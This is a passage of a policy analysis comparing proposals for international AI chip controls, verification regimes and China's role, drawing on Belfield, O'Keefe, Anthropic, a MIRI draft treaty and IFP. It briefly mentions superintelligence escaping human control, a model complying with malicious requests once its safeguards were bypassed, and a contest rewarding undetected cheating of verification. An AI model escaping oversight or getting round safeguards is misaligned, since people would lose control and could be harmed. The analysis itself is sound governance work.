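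Belfield answers the charge of unfairness by giving his agency a dual mandate like that of the IAEA, which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks for misuse. The AI agency would help members develop skills and computing infrastructure, and support joint projects for the public good. He notes that 178 of the 193 UN members have joined the IAEA. This is good evidence that an agency can inspect its members and still attract nearly all states, but weaker evidence that they were satisfied with the benefits. O'Keefe says that some people in the Global South feel the nuclear programmes fell short of their aims, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

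O'Keefe therefore wants the future recipients to take the lead in defining the benefits. States that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute, and each recipient could choose from a menu:

- subsidised access to frontier models
- help with adapting models to local needs
- reserved inference capacity
- training and other help to build up domestic skills
- cash

He doesn't estimate what this would cost. A €500 million fund, the size proposed in France, would buy roughly 20,000 H100s at $25,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run used as an example in earlier sections takes about 32,000. A fund of that size could support useful services in several countries, but it would not make up for being shut out of frontier development.

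### What a defector could keep

O'Keefe points out that if benefits are generous, a state could join, collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The severity of this risk depends on the form of the benefit, and the forms that best protect the regime tend to leave the recipient most vulnerable.

| Benefit | What a recipient keeps if it leaves | What it loses if the supplier withdraws |
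|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Nothing | The service, at once |
| Inference capacity in another country | Nothing | The service, at once |
| Chips on its own territory | The chips | Future chips and repairs |
| A copy of a model's weights | The weights | Updates |
| Training for its engineers | Their skills | Further training |
| Cash | Money already paid | Future payments |

A member has a much stronger reason to stay if other members provide remote services each year than if they deliver chips at the start. Suppose the benefits are worth 10 over five years, and the chips are equally useful each year. A state that leaves after one year keeps chips with 8 of that value still to come. If it had instead been receiving remote services worth 2 a year, it would lose the remaining 8.

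But the second arrangement lets the supplier cut the service off quickly, as the US letter to Anthropic showed. A health ministry that ran its hospitals on a subsidised AI model would be in a weak position if it disagreed with the US government about something unrelated.

Operating certificates signed by several governments could reduce both risks, but they are not ready yet. For now, members could place shared inference capacity in a third country that both sides trust. Cash and training are even safer for the regime because neither gives a state chips, although a government could spend the cash on smuggled ones.

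Richer members could protect the regime by investing in it before they receive any benefits. Belfield separately proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI, and compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partners. A country's tier reflects how much it contributes, how much technology it receives and its place in the queue for aircraft. A country that has invested heavily has a lot to lose by leaving. Investing first might suit the Gulf states, but it wouldn't work for a country that joined because it couldn't afford frontier AI.

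### Suspension and expulsion

Expulsion needs its own voting rule, because the accused state will always vote against it. Requiring unanimity among the remaining members would still let two friendly governments protect each other. Requiring a large majority of the other members would be more workable. Inspectors would make the technical finding, so that members could not vote out a country just because they disliked it.

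Full expulsion also makes it harder for members to monitor the country that worries them most, because an expelled state no longer has to admit inspectors or report its chips. Suspension would be a better first step. Suppliers would stop new deliveries, but the state would still have to report its chips and admit inspectors. Suppliers would resume deliveries once inspectors confirmed that the state had complied. Belfield's rule that a state can regain access fits this approach better than O'Keefe's threat to cut off hardware and software together. Members could also keep remote services for hospitals running until late in the dispute, since withdrawing them would mainly hurt patients.

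Each of these penalties would work better against some members than others. The regime could suspend Malaysia and continue much as before, but if it expelled the Netherlands, it would lose its control over the only machines that can make the most advanced chips.

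## The place of China in the designs

A regime of allied suppliers could also lose control of the supply of advanced AI chips if a country outside it learned to make enough of its own. China is the most likely to do so. It is the main target of the current controls, and it has the strongest AI developers outside the United States.

The proposals treat China in four different ways. Belfield would start without it but let it earn access to chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether it would be a member. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI developer, calls for democracies to secure a lead first and use it to shape the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes China a founder with a veto. How well any of these would work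 depends largely on how much computing China could do if the allies sold it nothing.

### A path to chips for a compliant China

Belfield sees advantages in including China in his International AI Agency. If every state that develops frontier AI belonged, none could gain by ignoring safeguards that slowed the others down. But he expects the agency to begin without China, because US-China relations are hostile, China objects to the chip controls, and the United States and its allies worry about Chinese espionage. An agency made up of US allies could also use the existing controls to give other states a reason to join.

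China could qualify later, like any other state, by complying with the safeguards. Belfield therefore thinks it is unfair to call his plan more hostile to China than the 2024 controls, which offered no such path.

That defence was stronger when he wrote it. Since January 2026 Washington has been willing to license sales of the H200 to vetted Chinese firms, and none of its published conditions concerns AI safety. The Secure Chips Agreement would offer newer chips, but in exchange for inspections. A Chinese official could reasonably wait to see whether Washington would relax the controls further without asking for anything in return.

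China might pass the legal part of the test fairly easily. Belfield lists a draft Chinese AI law among the measures that base extra scrutiny on training compute, and notes that China has committed in an official policy document to setting up an AI safety institute. Verification would be much harder. Suppliers would want assurance that military laboratories were not training the models that companies had agreed not to train, and Beijing would worry that the inspectors were gathering information about its AI industry for a rival.

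It is unclear how much access to advanced chips China would gain by complying with the regime. Belfield excludes China from his proposed US-led partnership to build frontier AI because of the risk of theft, and chipmakers might sell their newest products to this partnership first, or even exclusively. He presents the partnership and the inspection regime as separate scenarios that could work together. If both existed, China could pass every inspection and still be limited to chips a generation behind.

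The partnership could also let China check that there was no secret American project. As the main site of frontier training, the partnership could open itself to the kind of monitoring that the United States and Russia accepted under the START nuclear treaties. Beijing might value this more than chips. Belfield accepts that a Chinese government shut out of advanced AI could fear for its security and even its survival.

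### If China no longer needs allied chips

O'Keefe leaves open whether *Chips for Peace* should admit only democracies. He wants the United States to promote democratic uses of AI, but he expects its dangers to affect countries regardless of their political systems. In 2024 he saw some Chinese openness to preventing a catastrophe. He also writes that if China builds an independent chip industry, his plan would be seriously weakened unless China joined.

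Chinese developers could train frontier models outside the rules, and Chinese chipmakers could supply states that the regime had refused. The second would do more damage to conditional supply, because a government that lost its certification for skipping safety tests could order from Huawei instead.

Anthropic describes how such a trade might start before Chinese chips are as good as American ones. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies meet demand at home with American chips they buy under licence, smuggle or rent abroad. This frees older Chinese chips for data centres in other countries, especially poorer ones. H200 licences could then weaken a future safety regime even if every H200 stayed with its approved buyer. For now, Beijing's limits on H200 imports make this less likely.

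If the allies left China's membership undecided until its chips were good enough to force them to admit it, they would have much less to offer in return for its compliance. China would then join as another supplier that could undercut the rules, and the other members would need its consent to change them.

### What China can make, smuggle and rent

Chinese chipmakers are far behind. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants those restrictions tightened, though it did not make the calculations itself. The Huawei figures are based on company plans and leave out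 every other Chinese chipmaker.

Epoch AI's median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 provides a rough check. If those chips made up a third of China's computing power, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in all, or 9 percent of the world's stock, and about 1.3 million of them came from legal imports or Chinese factories.

China has much less compute than its rivals, but it may still have enough to be dangerous. The 10²⁶ FLOP run used as an example throughout would occupy only 1.6 percent of China's estimated stock. Even without the smuggled chips, China would have enough for about 40 of these runs at once. Developers need many of their chips to serve customers, and the stock is split among many owners, so the practical number is lower, though still well above one.

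New production adds to this. Suppose the world's stock of 22 million H100-equivalents grows 2.5-fold in 2026, adding 33 million, of which Nvidia makes 20 million. Huawei's output, at 4 percent of Nvidia's, would then be 800,000, enough for another 25 runs. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in 2027, Huawei's 2 percent would be 1 million, a quarter more than in 2026 even though its percentage had halved.

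Physical limits constrain how fast Chinese output can grow. According to Anthropic, China has no access to EUV lithography and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale, though its factories still benefit from gaps in the controls on older DUV machines and their maintenance. The MATCH Act is meant to close those gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* roughly estimates that the suppliers' hold could last until between 2032 and 2036.

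Chinese developers also use computing power outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule on rented computing is meant to stop this. Chip controls can do less about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic and other companies have publicly condemned the practice, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

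Whether allied control of chip supply gives enough leverage therefore depends on the aim. It will probably be enough to slow a commercial competitor for several more years. But refusing chips to China can no longer ensure that nobody trains a model above a fixed threshold, and the problem is worse at lower thresholds, since China could carry out thousands of training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at once.

### A lead first, then rules

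Anthropic wants Washington to act before Chinese developers catch up. Its paper argues that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington blocks smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, but that Chinese models might be only a few months behind if it loosens the controls. Anthropic sells frontier AI, so a longer American lead would also be good for its business.

In its paper, Anthropic argues for a US lead in AI partly because it does not want the Chinese Communist Party to have the best systems or to shape the norms for their use. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI could do much of that work. Anthropic also thinks a close race would discourage safety work, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. With a large lead, Washington could take more time and would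 have more influence over Beijing on AI governance. The company supports talks with Chinese experts in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by last year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These findings are a good reason to want Chinese developers to follow a safety standard, but a weaker reason to exclude them from the regime that sets it.

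A simple calculation gives an idea of how much time extra compute might buy. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If two countries had equally good algorithms and devoted the same share of their compute to training, the one with an eleventh as much would reach a given level after

ln 11 / ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years.

This is slightly above the top of Anthropic's range. But Anthropic describes the present American lead only as "at least several months", and blames evasion and distillation for the shortfall. There may be other reasons. American compute is divided among several competing companies, and Chinese engineers may get more out of each chip. If so, closing the loopholes would produce a smaller lead than the paper aims for.

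A year or two could still be useful. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders would benefit from having such a model well before attackers did.

The argument is weak on how a lead would turn into shared rules. The paper doesn't say what Washington would offer Beijing, how large the lead must be before negotiations start or what limits American companies would accept. In its optimistic scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and a government in that position would have little reason to bind itself. Beijing could foresee this and put more money into its own chips. Under Belfield's plan, China would at least know what it had to do to join.

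### The MIRI treaty

The MIRI researchers are concerned with a different danger, that artificial superintelligence could escape human control no matter who built it. They therefore believe an American lead would not make anyone safe. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to halt its development until someone can show how to build it safely, which could take decades.

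A halt of that kind has to include China. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement.

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Both must consent to any new policy, and either can veto a decision by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body, whom the council appoints for four years, can change the training limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Other member countries can propose amendments, but the council doesn't have to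 adopt them. The council's own amendments take effect as soon as it agrees on them.

Members would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The inspectors could examine all the code and data, and would allow only techniques on an approved list. A French company could therefore need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

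The MIRI draft also fixes a flaw in the treaty by Miotti and Wasil, which set the same upper limit but counted 32-bit operations. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations a developer actually performs, whichever is higher. It would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, and many could be downloaded, so a ban on using them would have been hopeless.

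### Gathering the chips into monitored buildings

To enforce the training limits, each member would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, while a company with a few dozen chips might have to move them into someone else's building and use them remotely. The researchers want few enough sites for inspectors to watch and want governments to be able to disable the chips quickly if a member breaks the agreement.

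They chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size is slow. Running efficiently, it would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. But eight such clusters linked together could reach the upper limit in three months, so the draft forbids owners from linking them and restricts research into training methods that would make this easier. Violators would be hard to find. The researchers think intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

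At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also fit slower cables between chips to hinder training, which needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, which the researchers admit other members might find unfair.

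The same body would track new chips from the factory onwards, starting with the memory and the processor. Any plant it could not monitor, in China or elsewhere, would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap how many chips members made each year, to stop any of them from stockpiling before leaving.

Export controls would then apply to all non-members, with a presumption of denial for AI chips. Members could normally sell these chips to one another. They would also need authorisation to sell non-members ordinary processors made at 28 nanometres or better, which would affect far more products than the AI chip controls do. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in a member country, though the researchers suggest that members could stop this too.

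### How this reverses the allied plan

In an allied coalition, the supplier states agree among themselves and use their control over chips to change China's behaviour, whereas under the MIRI draft the United States and China would agree first and then use that control on everyone else. The other suppliers would lose much of their independence, because any transfer of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the council's consent. The reason for this rule is that the machines can produce chips for years after a buyer leaves the agreement. ASML, for example, could not sell a lithography machine to Samsung without China's approval. The Dutch government already objects to American control over ASML's sales, and it would have to accept Chinese control as well.

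The researchers say the council could expand to include states with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have that leverage and would probably insist on seats before cooperating, and each new seat would add another veto.

As one of the two founders, China would gain equal authority and could import AI chips like any other member, but its companies would have to stop training models of a size they already train. The United States, the other founder, would give up its lead, which the researchers acknowledge as a drawback. For Belfield and O'Keefe, chips are a reward that helps a country compete at the frontier, but under this design no country would be allowed to compete there. Members would keep the right to run today's models.

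Taiwan is a particular problem, since it makes most of the chips and China claims it as its own territory. The researchers suggest an arrangement similar to the one for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. But the IAEA does not answer to Beijing, whereas China would have a veto over the technical body and receive all its information. Taiwan's government would have to let that body track production at TSMC, its most valuable company.

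### If one of the founders cheated

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only if the council approved the inspection by consensus. The two founders, the United States and China, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the agreement, so neither founder could use the council to punish the other.

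The draft relies on the United States and China watching each other. Both would run their own verification programmes using satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

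If a state found credible evidence of a superintelligence project, it could take "protective actions" as a last resort, ranging from sabotaging computers to military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. The researchers cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be much more believable against a small country than between the founders.

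A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during that time. Either founder seems unlikely to do this after deciding that the agreement threatened its security. The researchers mention stronger options, such as off-switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, or keeping important data centres in third countries. The off-switches would need tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist.

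A supply embargo can't stop China from reaching a low training threshold. The MIRI draft solves this problem for as long as two rivals keep agreeing, which they would have to do for decades. The allied designs require much less of Beijing at first, but they don't control training that China can already do with the chips it has.

### Whether the controls are worth anything in a negotiation

All four positions depend on an assumption about what China would give for chips. Chatham House thinks Washington overestimates their value. In its April 2026 analysis, it accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing resources, but argues that better algorithms, smuggling and cheaper ways to run models are weakening them. DeepSeek produced a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. The institute adds that a country's gains from AI increasingly depend on how widely people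 use it, and that small models on modest hardware can serve many of those uses.

It also criticises the last two US administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It proposes combining export controls with limits on training compute, controls on who can query a powerful model and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers. A rival would find it harder to get around all of these at once.

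Anthropic argues the opposite, that relaxing the controls would give up leverage. In its view, better algorithms don't replace compute, because researchers need large numbers of chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms. It says that selling chips to China would give Chinese developers the one important input they lack, and that the United States would lose the lead that might persuade China to negotiate.

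Anthropic and Chatham House disagree about how long the advantage will last. Anthropic is probably right that chip supply still limits companies at the frontier, and Chatham House has a good case that the controls won't keep a particular capability out of reach for long. But a control creates bargaining power only if the other side believes that some concession would get it lifted. Anthropic names no concession that would earn China more chips, and the Trump administration has offered chips without asking for a safety commitment, so neither approach has tested whether China would accept safeguards in return for chips.

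Chinese companies and the Chinese government also seem to value American chips differently. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge", and who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. It says that the Chinese who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who may hope to influence American policy. That may be true, but executives who want more chips have an interest too. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held them back. An offer that Alibaba would gladly accept may therefore win few concessions from the government, at least while the chips on offer are from an older generation.

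Chinese distrust of American motives would make Beijing less likely to accept any offer. Fudan University's analysis treats American export reviews and security standards as one strategy, and a Chinese official who agreed would probably see safeguards written by US allies as another part of it. This is a reason to give China a role in writing the standard, even if it could not import the newest chips until inspectors had checked its compliance.

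### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety, though on a much smaller scale than any of these plans propose. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described exchanges on the subject during trade consultations in September as "candid, in-depth and constructive". This is standard diplomatic language, but it shows that Beijing was content to be seen discussing AI with Washington while the chip controls remained in force.

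Days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to a regular channel, which the White House said would meet by November. Trump and Xi also agreed at their September summit to set up a system to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

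The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. His list also included the alert channel, but not chips or verification.

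An exchange of testing methods could help a future safety regime, because members would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous result. The alert channel is less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Without verification, each government would have to trust the other to report its own accidents, including those in military laboratories.

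Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. They were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington kept its chip policy separate from the dialogue. Its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit.

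## The order in which the steps are taken

The United States and China began their talks with testing methods and an alert channel, and left chips out. Most published plans would start with chip controls, on the expectation that a safety agreement would follow. Whichever comes first, the other may take years. Meanwhile, the world's stock of chips will grow, training will get cheaper, and suppliers' control over chipmaking may weaken.

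### Starting with chips, a package or a treaty

Belfield reaches his Secure Chips Agreement in four phases:

1. The supplier states give every new AI chip an identifier and record it in a registry.
2. They add random audits and a chain of custody for each chip.
3. They require security features built into the chips.
4. They stop large sales to states that don't take part in the safeguards.

The first three phases would help the existing export controls even if the fourth never happened. A government that wants to keep chips out of China already has a reason to track them, so the allies can start without agreeing on what safe AI development means. Belfield would start modestly, with technical working groups to discuss what data centres should report and how governments could share it. Features built into the chips come third because they need more research, and chipmakers can add the results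 to successive generations of chips. Meanwhile, the government safety institutes and the AI summits would work out the safeguards that the fourth phase depends on.

He writes that policymakers don't have to commit to the agreement soon and that building the institutions may take decades. His model is the nuclear system, in which states founded the IAEA in 1957, negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty about ten years later and settled the standard inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. In his separate plan for an allied partnership to build frontier AI, "agreements with adversaries" is the last of five phases, after the partners have run a pilot, expanded it and absorbed the remaining projects.

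O'Keefe does not set out phases, because his three commitments (regulation, benefit-sharing and export controls) form one bargain, but he expects them to arrive unevenly. The suppliers already coordinate their export controls and may eventually want formal procedures, partly to restrain the stronger members from acting alone. *Chips for Peace* could therefore look at first like a new COCOM.

Starting that way conflicts with his wish for the states that would receive benefits to be represented early, because an export-control club does not include them. A government invited in three years later would find the control lists already written and the benefits promised but not yet delivered. The founders could avoid this by signing all three commitments at once and carrying them out at different speeds.

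*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI, puts political steps first. It sketches six stages, which it calls a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including data centre locations, and give notice of very large training runs. The third stage brings negotiations over binding limits and trials of ways to verify chip use, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then, if that succeeds, building superintelligence.

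The researchers also list measures that governments could begin today. The United States and others could locate AI chips, research features built into them, keep chipmaking within a small group of countries and set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. They could also avoid building covert data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Much of this overlaps with Belfield's first phase, although the two plans would use the information for different purposes. The main difference is that under the MIRI list, American officials would work with China from the beginning, for example on standards for testing whether open models could help someone make biological weapons.

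### Building the means of verification first

A third approach, developing the tools for an agreement before deciding its terms, gained support in 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

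The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting a deliberate pace. Their text never mentions chips, and a government could respond to it in many ways.

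The Institute for Progress, or IFP, answered in August with 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. It argues that governments wanting a reliable deal today would need intrusive measures such as mass inspections or data centre shutdowns, so an agreement to pace AI development might amount to a pause. Better verification tools would let governments restrict only the most dangerous work. IFP's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people in the world work on such tools.

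IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would give researchers hardware to experiment on and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. IFP also proposes a contest in which each team runs real AI workloads on a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest is a sensible way to find weaknesses early, though IFP concedes that no contest can match the effort a hostile intelligence service would make.

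Some of the methods would work on chips that companies already own. Power meters, for example, could help distinguish a large training run from the ordinary use of finished models, because training tends to draw more power, in coordinated peaks. Nobody yet knows whether the meters would stay reliable if an operator disguised its power use.

Recommendations 22 and 23 deal with diplomacy. Under Recommendation 22, the United States would use its dialogue with China to draft common guidelines for periods of very rapid progress. The two sides would also start discussing which verification methods to use and whether they or a third party would do the checking. Under Recommendation 23, the ten members of an international network of AI institutes would work on the same questions with countries outside the network, such as China. IFP includes third countries because American and Chinese developers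 both run large amounts of computing there.

IFP recommends tightening the chip controls to lengthen the American lead, which it puts at about eight months, and so give Washington more time and leverage. It also recommends that BIS keep a registry of American chips to stop diversion and support verification. Neither recommendation offers anyone chips in return for safety.

This plan can start without Chinese consent, but China may not trust what it produces. IFP acknowledges in a footnote that US government involvement could reduce foreign confidence in the technology, but decides that speed matters more. It also wants American intelligence agencies to test the pilot data centre for weaknesses. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the agencies would report every weakness they found. For that reason alone, recommendation 22's talks about methods should begin while the designs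 can still change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express describes his three steps in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last.

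Amodei supports restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that democracies can slow down without being overtaken. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a large lead would provide "breathing room". He thinks a worldwide agreement to pause is unlikely. The verification he proposes relies on people, who could start work long before tamper-resistant hardware is ready. They could learn a great deal about a company that let them in, but they wouldn't find undeclared data centres.

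### What each order assumes

| Plan | First step | Trust | Technology | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Allies track new chips | Allies share data with one another, and China can join later | Built-in features arrive before supply becomes conditional | Years or decades |
| O'Keefe | One bargain, perhaps beginning as an export club | Members regulate their own companies in good faith | Nobody knows yet how well verification can work | No timetable |
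| MIRI draft | US-China declarations and disclosures | Very little, so each side checks for itself | Inspectors on site can start before built-in features are ready | Short, because delay spreads the hardware |
| IFP | Research on verification, with tighter chip controls | None at the start | Money and testing can turn early ideas into usable tools | Possibly short |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies | Companies admit outsiders, while democracies stay ahead of China | People can check what hardware can't | A year or two gained would help a lot |

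Belfield's order is the most vulnerable to delay. By the earlier estimates, chips with adequate security features might not be common until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, when the suppliers' hold on chipmaking could already be weakening. If the fourth phase waited for the third, the allies might attach safety conditions to their chips just as buyers found other suppliers.

The fourth phase doesn't have to wait for new hardware. A state can pass a law, register its chips and admit auditors to its largest data centres without it, and suppliers could judge the state on those steps. The MIRI researchers similarly propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, then reducing inspections as built-in features improve. This approach would cost more and be more intrusive, so an allied regime would probably have to limit it to a few dozen sites.

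The AI companies' own forecasts leave even less time. IFP cites statements by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic suggesting that AI research will be fully automated by about 2028. Both men have a commercial interest in sounding confident, but even if full automation came four years later, it would arrive at about the same time as the first widely used secure chips.

The MIRI stages have a different weakness. In the second stage, each government tells the other where its data centres are, but methods for checking chip use are not tested until the third, so each side would have to rely on its intelligence services to discover what the other had left out. IFP expects a similar reliance on intelligence if governments need a deal before the technology is ready, and recommends that American agencies start tracking foreign computing power now, much as they track nuclear material. That tracking would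 be useful under any of these plans, including an allied one.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

How much the unregistered older chips matter depends on how fast the world's computing power grows.

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows g-fold a year, the registry covers every new chip and nobody retires an old one. After t years, the share outside the registry is

g⁻ᵗ.

At g = 2.5, the growth rate in Epoch AI's sales data, this gives the figure of about 6 percent after three years mentioned earlier. Now suppose that a share s of new computing power comes from factories outside the regime. The uncovered share becomes

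s + (1 − s) g⁻ᵗ.

If s is 10 percent, about 16 percent is uncovered after three years, and the figure cannot fall below 10 percent however long the regime lasts.

If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Sales could slow if electricity runs short or investors lose patience, so the table also gives results for slower and faster growth.

| Yearly growth | Uncovered after three years if all new chips are covered | If 3 percent of new compute is outside | If 10 percent is outside |
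|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| 3-fold | 4% | 7% | 13% |

An s of a tenth looks pessimistic for now. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, so Chinese factories would account for 1 or 2 percent of new supply. Smuggled chips add to that, and Epoch AI estimates that they make up about 3 percent of the world's stock. Together, these figures suggest an s of perhaps 3 to 5 percent. It could reach a tenth if Chinese output grew several times faster than everyone else's or if a major supplier left the regime.

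Old chips become less of a problem over time, while new chips can keep escaping registration. If a tenth of new computing power is outside the regime, unregistered new chips will provide more computing power than the old chips after about 2.6 years. If the share is 3 percent, this takes just under four years. A regime expected to last longer than that should therefore put more effort into monitoring factories and shipments than into finding old chips.

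The MIRI researchers also warn that hardware will spread the longer an agreement takes. For any given target date, each year of delay multiplies by 2.5 the share of computing power in chips that predate the registry. A registry that opened at the end of 2026 and caught every new chip would leave about 1 percent of the world's computing power uncovered five years later. If it opened at the end of 2028, the figure on the same date would be 6 percent. Starting from the estimate of 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the stock that the registry had missed would grow from 55 million to about 340 million during those two years.

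The same formula gives a more favorable result for built-in features. If every chip sold after a certain date had them, such chips would provide 84 percent of the world's computing power within two years. Using two years instead of the four allowed in the earlier estimate would bring the arrival of secure chips forward to between mid-2030 and the end of 2032. In practice, chipmakers sell old designs alongside new ones for some time, so the transition would probably take between two and four years.

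For a group that wants only one dangerous capability, gains in training efficiency matter more than these shares. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, counting better data and better training after the main run. Earlier sections used a threefold improvement as an illustration. At the tenfold rate, a model that takes 32,000 H100s to train today would take 32 in three years. Over the same period, the old chips' share of world computing would fall to a fifteenth, but each chip could do a thousand times more towards that capability.

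No sequence of registries and audits can keep up with that. IFP accepts that high-risk capabilities will eventually spread, so it also recommends spending on defences, such as finding and patching software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling respirators. Chip controls could give governments a few years to put these defences in place.

### Whether tighter controls keep the option open

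Belfield thinks that the allies will strengthen their controls whatever happens, and that doing so preserves the option of using chips to enforce safeguards later. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei likewise listed chip export controls among the measures that "preserve optionality", along with transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs, but he added that such measures are not enough. IFP favours steps that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and it thinks chip controls qualify because they help national security either way.

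The argument rests on a sound premise, that a government can relax a control later but can't recall chips already sold. If it doesn't yet know how dangerous frontier AI will be, it has reason to prefer controls, which it can reverse. But keeping the option open only helps if a future government can and will use it for safety, and the controls themselves may make that less likely.

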